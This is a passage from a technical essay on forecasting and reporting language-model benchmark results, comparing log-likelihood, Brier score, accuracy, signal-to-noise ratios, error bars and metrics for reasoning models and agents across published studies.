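The models came from five open families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and had 70 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question and each family, they calculated the correlation between compute and score across the family's models and checkpoints. A correlation of 1 would mean the score on that question rose perfectly in step with compute.

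On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Converting the log-likelihood into a probability did not change the rank correlation, because it keeps the models in the same order. Dividing by the total probability of the answer options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%. Converting the result into a Brier score barely changed this share, and converting it into accuracy weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

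The damage happens at the division because that is where the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose that a question has four options and that a larger model doubles the probability of the correct one:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 |
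| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The log-likelihood of the correct answer can improve by 0.69 nats while the model's answer changes from right to wrong. This can happen when a model learns something true but incomplete. For example, a model that learns that the capital of Australia must be a well-known Australian city will give more probability to both Canberra and Sydney, and its answer becomes wrong if Sydney overtakes Canberra.

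In this example the Brier score gets worse, so it describes the change better than the log-likelihood does. But forecasting the Brier score also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. The log-likelihood of the correct answer leaves those probabilities out, which makes it easier to forecast but also means it can't determine whether the answer will be right.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't average out over a whole benchmark, because shifting probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of those options is close to overtaking the correct one. The average probability of wrong options across a benchmark therefore doesn't help much in predicting accuracy. A forecaster would need a separate curve for every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, so it might be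 possible to fit such curves, but among models that give the correct option the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude.

The MMLU forecasts suggest that this is a smaller problem for a benchmark's total score than for its individual questions. When models share a design and training data, the number of questions they answer wrongly can fall steadily as loss improves, even if nobody can predict which ones. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each question's score follows compute, but did not test how accurate a forecast of the total would be.

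Bhagia and colleagues tried to account for the wrong options in their forecast by replacing the loss on the correct answer with a cross-entropy computed over all the options. When they used its true value for the target models, their estimates of accuracy improved slightly, with an average relative error of 2.75% against 3.6%. But it was difficult to predict that value precisely enough from the small models, because tiny differences in it correspond to large differences in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. The complete forecasts were off by more than 5 points on average, and by 9 to 10 on MMLU. The analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues would lead us to expect this, since the new metric was closer to accuracy and also harder to extrapolate.

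### Extrapolating accuracy directly

A forecast can also do without the continuous metric. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

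If α is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. A model family that starts at 1% would then reach 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases. With only two constants, the formula produces the familiar slow start, steep rise and gradual levelling off. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's mathematical model of emergence has the same form, with the number of parameters in place of compute. OpenAI's law for HumanEval is similar, but it takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, whereas Krajewski and colleagues average first.

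The Apple researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curves to runs that used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared the direct law with a more flexible direct curve, which allows one change of slope, and with two-step forecasts based on the log-likelihood of the answer.

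| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct curve with one change of slope | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line from log-likelihood to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve from log-likelihood to accuracy | 4.7 |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the two-step forecasts to the second curve amplifying any mistake in the first. They found that the choice of continuous metric made little difference. Log-probability, the Brier score and held-out loss all tracked accuracy closely among the models they had trained.

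In a separate set of results, the direct law was off by 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on the word problems of GSM8K, its largest error. The more flexible curve did better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the main argument for the simpler formula is that its performance is steadier.

This seems to contradict Bhagia and colleagues, who also tried a direct, single-step forecast and reported average errors above 30 points. But their formula had seven constants fitted to only 16 finished models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not depend on model size at all. These are reasons to distrust their formula more than direct forecasting in general. However, Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated across a factor of 80 to 200 in compute, and Krajewski and colleagues across a factor of 6.7 at most, so the Apple results don't show that the direct law would still be more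 accurate over the longer distance.

Direct forecasts require small models that already do better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores varied too much. Continuous metrics have a similar limit. Log-likelihood can improve while accuracy is flat, but fitting the curve from log-likelihood to accuracy also requires some models that score above chance, to show where accuracy starts to rise. This is why Bhagia and colleagues needed the target models' own checkpoints for lettered questions. If every available model lacks an ability, either method can at most extrapolate a curve fitted to another benchmark.

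The constants also depend on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web text, instead of their mixture of web pages, code and mathematics, eight benchmarks still followed the law, but code and mathematics scores stayed at chance. They fitted the law only to models that had just been pretrained, and they warn that instruction tuning or other later training might require a different formula.

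### Learning from the earlier part of a run

A developer who has started a training run can use the scores of its early checkpoints to predict later ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how a language model's accuracy will develop. NeuNeu receives the model's accuracy at past checkpoints and the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text, which an average loss would combine into one number.

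The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, with model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. They tested it on new runs, using the first 20% of each run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 points. An S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from held-out loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

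Most of the improvement had little to do with loss. About 90% of it remained when Hu, Pan and colleagues removed the token probabilities and let the network see only past accuracies. Adding the average probability to those accuracies brought no overall benefit, while adding all the individual token probabilities accounted for the other 10%. The benefit of the full set varied between benchmarks:

| Average error (percentage points) | Past accuracies only | With token probabilities |
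|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 1.38 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| MMLU | 2.11 | 2.02 |

A baseline that always predicts the average MMLU accuracy of the training runs has an error of 3.9 points, because models this small differ so little on MMLU. The S-shaped curve's error was 3.6 points, barely better than the baseline. NeuNeu's error of 2.0 points is a clear improvement, but it is little evidence of how well NeuNeu would predict the accuracy of a model that scores well above chance.

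The test runs included models from other families, with up to 12 billion parameters, and one 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers. On these, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large as on runs that differed from the training data only in their random seed. NeuNeu had the lowest error on these models too. It predicts a range as well as a single value, and 77.6% of the actual scores fell within ranges meant to contain 80% of them. A developer deciding whether to continue an expensive run would want such ranges, but Krajewski and colleagues don't give them.

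*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports another case where average loss was a poor guide. The task was to extrapolate ARC-Challenge accuracy along the training run of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model. Typical errors were 13 points for an exponential curve based on cross-entropy loss and 7 for an S-shaped curve. A proxy based on top-3 accuracy, which counts how often the right token is among the model's three most probable, reduced the error to 2 points. The difference is large, but it comes from one benchmark in one run. The two-step ladder's large errors also suggest that ARC-Challenge is unusually difficult to forecast.

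### How many benchmarks follow a curve

Researchers who publish a forecasting method naturally tend to show benchmarks on which it works. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked each for a regular relationship between held-out loss and performance. They looked for the form

performance = a × exp(c × loss) + b

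and found a close fit on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

The 39% depends partly on the choice of formula. Lourie, Hu and Cho count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat part, but Bhagia and colleagues fitted that shape with some success. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often one simple curve works, but not of how many tasks could be forecast by any method. Gadre and colleagues found that the average over many tasks was much more regular than results on individual tasks. This average helps a developer choose a model size but doesn't show whether the model will have a particular skill.

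The choice of validation text also affected the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared better at any given loss. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which corpus appeared better.

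Small changes to the test had similar effects. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ scores showed a trend in one study but not in the other, where the models' losses were too close together to reveal it. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that researchers have to check for a regular trend in their own setting before they rely on one.

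Some of the irregularity may come from badly tuned small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried different numbers of training settings, such as learning rates, at each model size and kept the best. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not see a reliable scaling law even for pretraining loss. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. For models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

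A ladder of small models can therefore look erratic because some were trained with poor settings, and a benchmark forecast based on them would be less reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues did not test how much of the 61% poor settings explain. Better tuning also would not stop a wrong option from overtaking the right one.

### Which continuous metric to publish

The best metric for forecasting the accuracy of a larger model with the same design and data is the log-likelihood of the full text of the correct answer, reported in bits per byte. It has the best evidence for forecasts far beyond the models measured, and it can improve before accuracy does. A value for the finished model alone is of little use for this. Readers also need the metric, the accuracy and the amount of training for several smaller models, because the relationship between the metric and accuracy differs between benchmarks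 and possibly between training corpora.

To understand a multiple-choice result, readers need the probability the model gave every option on every question. With these probabilities, outside researchers can calculate accuracy, the Brier score and the correct option's share, and they can see whether the model narrowly missed a question or strongly preferred a wrong answer. If a developer can publish only one number about how a model distributes its confidence, the Brier score is a reasonable choice. It should not be the basis of a forecast, since it depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong options, which also makes accuracy hard to predict.

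Once smaller models or early checkpoints score clearly above chance, their accuracies are the most useful results to publish for a short-range forecast. Evidence from Apple and NeuNeu suggests that adding an average loss then helps little. Token-level losses can help more, and developers already compute them when they measure held-out loss. Developers would only need to save the values before averaging and use a public text so that others can do the same.

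For model-written code, early results with the mean log pass rate are good, provided the developer lists the problems it excluded and the number of attempts per problem. The developer also has to report the ordinary pass rate, because neither number can be calculated from the other.

If all the smaller models still score at chance, none of these metrics can reliably predict the model size at which accuracy will rise, so a developer should not present a steady improvement in log-likelihood as a forecast of accuracy.

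## Does a continuous metric compare models more reliably?

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between models. Before an expensive training run, a developer typically trains a small model on each of several candidate datasets and keeps the dataset whose model scores best. Readers of a model release also compare scores, for example when one model scores 42% and another 41%. In either case, the difference may be due to chance. A continuous metric would make these comparisons more reliable if its scores varied less by chance, relative to the real differences between models.

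### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measure how well a benchmark separates models. *Noise* is the fluctuation in one model's score between checkpoints late in training, when the model is barely changing. *Signal* is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute.

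noise = standard deviation of one model's last n checkpoint scores ÷ their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score of the models

signal-to-noise ratio = signal ÷ noise

Suppose that 25 models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and that the late checkpoints of a typical model have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is the range divided by the mean, 6/33 or about 0.18. The noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean, 0.5/33 or about 0.015. The ratio of signal to noise is 12. Dividing by the mean removes the units, so the ratio can be compared between accuracy and bits per byte (BPB).

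The ratio has to include the spread between models, because a score can be steady across training runs and still be useless for comparing models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the mean score of ten training runs by the standard deviation across those runs. By that measure, continuous metrics did better than binary ones on all ten benchmarks compared. On MMLU with lettered options, the ratio was 348 for the probability of the correct answer and 52 for accuracy. But the average probability was 0.251, the level of guessing, so this very steady metric measured almost nothing of what the models knew.

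Heineman and colleagues tested their own ratio on models trained on 25 different text collections, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they checked whether small models and 1-billion-parameter models agreed on which was better:

decision accuracy = pairs ranked the same way at both sizes ÷ all pairs

Random guessing would get about half of the 300 pairs right. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with decision accuracy. On HellaSwag, for example, scores were steady but close together, and on ARC-Challenge they were far apart but fluctuated a lot. The researchers tried about 20 measures of signal and kept the one with the strongest correlation, so the 63% is probably a little too high.

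They also used Bhagia and colleagues' small models to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. In total, they evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code.

### Replacing the usual score with bits per byte

For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues compared the usual score, such as accuracy, exact match or pass rate, with the BPB of the correct answer. Decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion. Forecast error is the difference between the predicted and actual results, as a percentage of the actual result. Each cell gives the figure for the usual score first, then the figure for BPB.

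| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Forecast error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3 → 95.0 | 9.7 → 2.1 |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
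| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 3.6 → 5.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| Jeopardy (quiz clues) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |

A ratio of 1.2 on GSM8K means the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of one model's scores across its late checkpoints. Such scores are too noisy to guide the choice of a dataset. The biggest gains from BPB were on mathematics and code, where models this small rarely produce a correct solution.

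The paper reports better decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. Accuracy rose on 25 of the 30, fell on three and didn't change on two, so the 90% figure apparently includes the two ties. A higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose almost eightfold, but decision accuracy fell by 3 points.

Forecast error fell on 73.3% of the benchmarks. The large increases on SQuAD and Jeopardy partly reflect the use of relative error. The paper's figures imply that the 13-billion-parameter model reached only about 0.15 BPB on SQuAD, so a miss of 0.05 was a third of the actual value. More importantly, the BPB column measures error in predicting BPB, so a developer who wants to know the model's accuracy would still have to convert the forecast, which adds its own error.

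Accuracy is noisier partly because a tiny change in the probabilities can flip the answer when two options are nearly tied. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) studied eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model and found that these near-ties explained the extra variation between runs on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge. Many of the flips cancel out over HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, which helps explain why its total score is steady even though individual answers change between runs.

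### Predicting which model solves more problems

Decision accuracy in *Signal and Noise* uses the same metric for the small and large models. The 90% on Minerva MATH therefore means that a dataset with better BPB at 150 million parameters usually also had better BPB at 1 billion. It doesn't show which of the larger models would solve more problems.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this more directly. They trained the models on the 25 text collections that Heineman and colleagues later used. The 1,050 models covered 14 sizes, with three random seeds for each size and collection. They ranked the small models by continuous metrics but treated the 1-billion-parameter models' ranking by accuracy, averaged over three runs, as the correct one.

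Switching the small models' metric from pass rate to the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP from around chance to about 80%. This is good evidence for the continuous metric, because the larger models were still scored by the share of their programs that worked. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, decision accuracy stayed near chance after the switch. It exceeded 80% only when the larger models were also scored with the continuous metric.

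One explanation is that the probability of a reference solution is a poor guide to mathematical ability. Another is that models with 1 billion parameters solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly luck, which no metric could predict. The low signal-to-noise ratios of 1.9 and 1.2 for the usual mathematics scores fit the second explanation. To settle the question, researchers would need larger target models that solve a reasonable share of the problems.

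On multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability of the correct answer ranked most of the small models at least as well as accuracy did. So did the total probability of all the options, including the wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total shows whether a model has seen text on the subject. That helps a developer choose data, but it would be weak evidence that one finished model answers questions better than another.

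The advantage also faded as the small models grew. Above about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the continuous metrics that penalise wrong options tended to give better rankings than the probability of the correct answer alone.

Results for larger models also suggest that the binary metric's disadvantage shrinks on hard benchmarks. With its usual binary score, Minerva MATH had a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3 among models comparable to the smallest OLMo 2, 9.3 at the 7-billion-parameter scale and 10.2 at 32 billion. On SocialIQA, an easier benchmark, the ratio fell from 8.7 to 5.2 to 2.0 as the models' scores moved closer together. Developers comparing large models therefore have less need for BPB on hard problems than the small-model results suggest, provided the models solve some of the problems and fail others.

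### Averaging several checkpoints

Developers usually report the score of the final checkpoint, but the previous checkpoint might have scored noticeably higher or lower. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues saw accuracy on ARC-Challenge vary by 1.7 percentage points, or about 20 questions. If another model scored one point higher at its final checkpoint, the two could easily have ranked the other way around a little earlier in training.

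Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces this noise without extra training. When the researchers ranked models by average BPB over all 30 benchmarks, averaging scores from the last five checkpoints at both sizes raised decision accuracy by 2.4 points. With the usual scores, it rose from 62% to 77%.

Averaging checkpoints produced only small gains in decision accuracy on individual benchmarks. With BPB, accuracy rose on 12 of the 19 knowledge benchmarks, fell on six and stayed the same on one, and no change was larger than 1.6 points. The figures for mathematics and code did not change. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 points on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval.

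Averaging also helps developers who want to stop a run early, because at almost every stage of training, a moving average of recent scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint's score did.

Users receive the final checkpoint, so a developer could publish its score along with the average and standard deviation across checkpoints. Five checkpoints are enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and 20 gave an estimate within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value for nearly all the benchmarks tested.

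Averaging checkpoints doesn't remove the effect of a run's random seed, because an unlucky seed affects all the late checkpoints and therefore their average. The paper also reports 20 additional training runs that varied either the initial parameters or the order of the data. Benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs, so measuring checkpoint noise is a way to spot unreliable benchmarks that takes little compute.

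### Error bars for pass or fail

A developer can also keep the binary metric and report its uncertainty. The usual method treats the N questions as a random sample from all the questions the benchmark could have contained. If a model gets a share p of them right, the *standard error* is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above. These are the results for a model that scores 70%:

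| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 61.0% to 79.0% | 12.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 67.2% to 72.8% | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 69.1% to 70.9% | 1.3 points |

The last column assumes that the two models have similar scores and answered different sets of questions. With ten times as many questions, the interval is about a third as wide.

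In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large sample roughly follows a normal distribution. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

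The method fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. If a model gets none of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if the evaluator were certain that the model could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 16% for this result, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, which also has an upper limit of 16%.

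A score is less certain when its questions are related. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may miss most of them, so 1,000 questions grouped this way give less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for these clusters can more than triple the standard error. The paper recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

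More questions also don't necessarily make a benchmark better at ranking models. When Heineman and colleagues took random samples of questions, some benchmarks improved little beyond about 1,000 questions. A sample of 1,000 ARC-Easy questions gave higher decision accuracy than all 14,042 MMLU questions. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 points.

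They suggest that low ratios may be a sign of faulty questions. Earlier work had found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. However, we would expect about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence.

### Questions, attempts and training runs

For models that write their own answers, another source of uncertainty is that repeated attempts differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates it from the choice of questions:

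total variance = variance of the pass rates between questions + average variance between attempts at the same question

One model might have a 50% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, and with one attempt per question both scores have the same standard error. Averaging many attempts per question would remove nearly all of the first model's standard error but none of the second's, which comes entirely from which questions the benchmark happens to include.

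A *paired comparison* reduces the uncertainty further by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, model B solves 40 that model A misses, and A solves 20 that B misses. B leads by 2 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about 0.8 points, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. If the models had scored around 70% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 2 points, and the same lead could easily have been luck.

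Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging over repeated attempts help on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. If two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant when neither method is used. Either method alone reduces that to 8 points, and the two together reduce it to between 2 and 4. They can therefore make a binary metric much more sensitive without adding questions.

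Neither the standard error nor repeated attempts show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again. Madaan and colleagues measured this with ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters. They found that the standard deviation between runs was generally smaller than the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions. But a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the table below divides it by 1.96 to make the two figures comparable.

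| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard error from questions | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MMLU (lettered options) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

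On small benchmarks, the choice of questions creates more uncertainty than variation between runs does. The reverse is true on MMLU and TriviaQA, which have over 11,000 questions each. Scoring MMLU's written-out options instead of letters reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.57 to 0.22 points.

Variation between runs can be even larger in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each run on the same benchmark, using the model's most probable answer. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. The project had previously treated smaller differences between recipes as real.

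Wang objects to judging whether a result is significant by the variation between seeds, and names *Signal and Noise* as an example. Every checkpoint and every run answers the same questions, so the variation between their scores doesn't reflect how much the result depends on the choice of questions. For example, two models could get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right at every checkpoint, but a different set of 100 questions might easily reverse their order.

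Heineman and colleagues point to BoolQ, where the standard error from the choice of questions is low but scores vary a lot between checkpoints. An evaluator who reported only the standard error would be too confident about BoolQ, just as reporting only checkpoint noise would make them too confident about the 100 true-or-false questions.

One of Wang's examples combines several of these methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that a model either fixes or doesn't. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher throughout. The difference was not statistically significant without pairing, and with pairing it was 1.7 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Also averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors, still with a binary metric. Outside researchers can make such comparisons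 only if developers publish the result for every problem, preferably from several checkpoints or attempts.

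## What to pair with pass or fail for reasoning models and agents

An AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, may read dozens of files, run tests and rewrite its own code before it submits a fix for a SWE-bench problem. A reasoning model may write pages of working before it answers a mathematics question. In both cases an evaluator can record whether the final result is right, but has trouble finding a continuous metric to report with it. The log-likelihood of the correct answer works well for base models on short questions, but is much less meaningful for agents and reasoning models.

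### Why the probability of the answer is hard to use

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24. If the model has to answer at once, it might give 408 a probability of 0.05. If it can write out its working first, it might reach 408 in 95% of attempts. (Both numbers are invented.) The user cares about the second figure, which is a sum over every piece of working that the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(working | question) × P(answer | question, working)

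An evaluator can only sample some of the possible workings. By the end of each sampled working, the answer is usually fixed, so the probability of the correct answer, 408, is close to 0 or 1. The average of these probabilities is then almost the same as the share of correct answers, so calculating it adds little to the pass rate.

The evaluator could instead compute the likelihood the model assigns to a reference solution. But a problem usually has many valid solutions, each with many possible wordings. If the reference has 500 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the whole reference has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, even if the model solves the problem every time in its own words. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens gives a more manageable number, but it still depends heavily on wording and layout.

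Agents add a further problem because part of the text comes from the computer they work on. If an agent opens a different file from the one opened in the reference run, it gets different output, and the rest of the reference no longer matches its situation. The probabilities it assigns to the reference actions therefore measure how closely it would imitate that run, but give little information about whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

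Post-training also changes what the probabilities mean, because reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for predicting text. If a model learns to begin every reply with "Let me work through this", the probability that it begins with 408 falls to nearly zero, even though its multiplication may have improved. Post-training can also make a model's confidence less accurate. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the pretrained model's confidence on part of MMLU closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after post-training. A difference in log-likelihood between two post-trained models may therefore reflect style or overconfidence. Outside researchers often can't calculate that difference, because many services withhold the probabilities.

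### Scoring reference reasoning

Some researchers have tried to make the likelihood of a reference solution a more useful metric by choosing more carefully which text and tokens to score. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a model with 1 billion parameters to predict a large model's reasoning scores. On the competition problems of MATH500, the small model's accuracy was so noisy that it trended downward over training.

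Their method, rBridge, uses reasoning written by a frontier model as the reference. This text was much closer to what a base model expects than the benchmarks' own solutions were, and the average negative log-likelihood per token fell by 74.7% across five benchmarks. rBridge then weights each token by the frontier model's confidence in it:

token score = −ln p(token, small model) × weight(token, frontier model)

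The confidence weights are meant to emphasise steps that matter to the solution over formatting. It isn't obvious that they do, since a model can assign high confidence to a line break and low confidence to its choice of method, but removing the weights made the predictions worse.

Koh and colleagues compared checkpoints of the small model with checkpoints of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same amount of the same text. Across six benchmarks, the average error in predicting the larger models' scores was 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The test checkpoints came from the same training runs as those used to fit the curves, so this was closer to interpolation than to forecasting.

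*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* attempts the harder task of ranking 18 finished reasoning models from six families on difficult mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Three open models generated the reference reasoning, and each of the 18 models processed the last 1,000 tokens of it. The researchers computed 80 statistics from the probabilities each model assigned, such as how often the reference token was among the model's five most probable, giving common words extra weight.

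| Predictor | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The researchers chose the statistics and their weights on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two. They made the choice using a random 60% of the models but tested on all 18, so they had already used most of the models in each test to set the weights. The correlation for a new model family could be lower.

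I think rBridge's low correlation across model families is the most useful result for reporting. rBridge tracked progress within a training run well but ranked models from different families no better than ordinary loss did. Differences in later training are a likely reason. The combined score does much better, but a developer can't publish it alone because its weights come from other models' benchmark results. No single statistic was best in every setting.

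The approach looks more promising within one model's post-training. The selected statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy across checkpoints of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the base model, the method's forecasts from a run about one eighteenth as long were off by 2 points on ARC-Challenge and by an average of 2.4 points over ten benchmarks. Forecasts from loss were off by an average of 5.9 points, though the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents.

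### Extrapolating the pass rate

Another option is to skip the reference and forecast the pass rate itself, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's programming. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. One of their formulas relates pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, to training compute C:

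−ln(pass@k) = E + A/C^α

All three constants depend on k. On GSM8K, forecasts of the largest model's pass@k for k = 1 or k = 100 became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. The error then settled at around 10% of −ln(pass@k). If the true pass rate were 10%, the forecast would be between about 8% and 13%.

The fitted constants are less trustworthy than the forecasts. With one attempt per problem, E was about 2, which taken literally means that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above 14%. A second formula, based on parameters and training tokens, put E at 3.87, which lowers the ceiling to 2%. Other models solve most of GSM8K, so neither ceiling is a real limit for language models. With 100 or more attempts per problem, E falls to about zero and the implied ceiling rises to about 100%.

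A third formula predicts the pass rate from the average probability of the reference solutions. Its constants barely changed even when the researchers fitted it to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the formula requires the target's own reference probabilities, so anyone forecasting an untrained model has to predict those first. Its accuracy on the largest model was also no better overall. Pythia models have had no reinforcement learning, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether any of these relationships still hold after it.

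### Repeating each task

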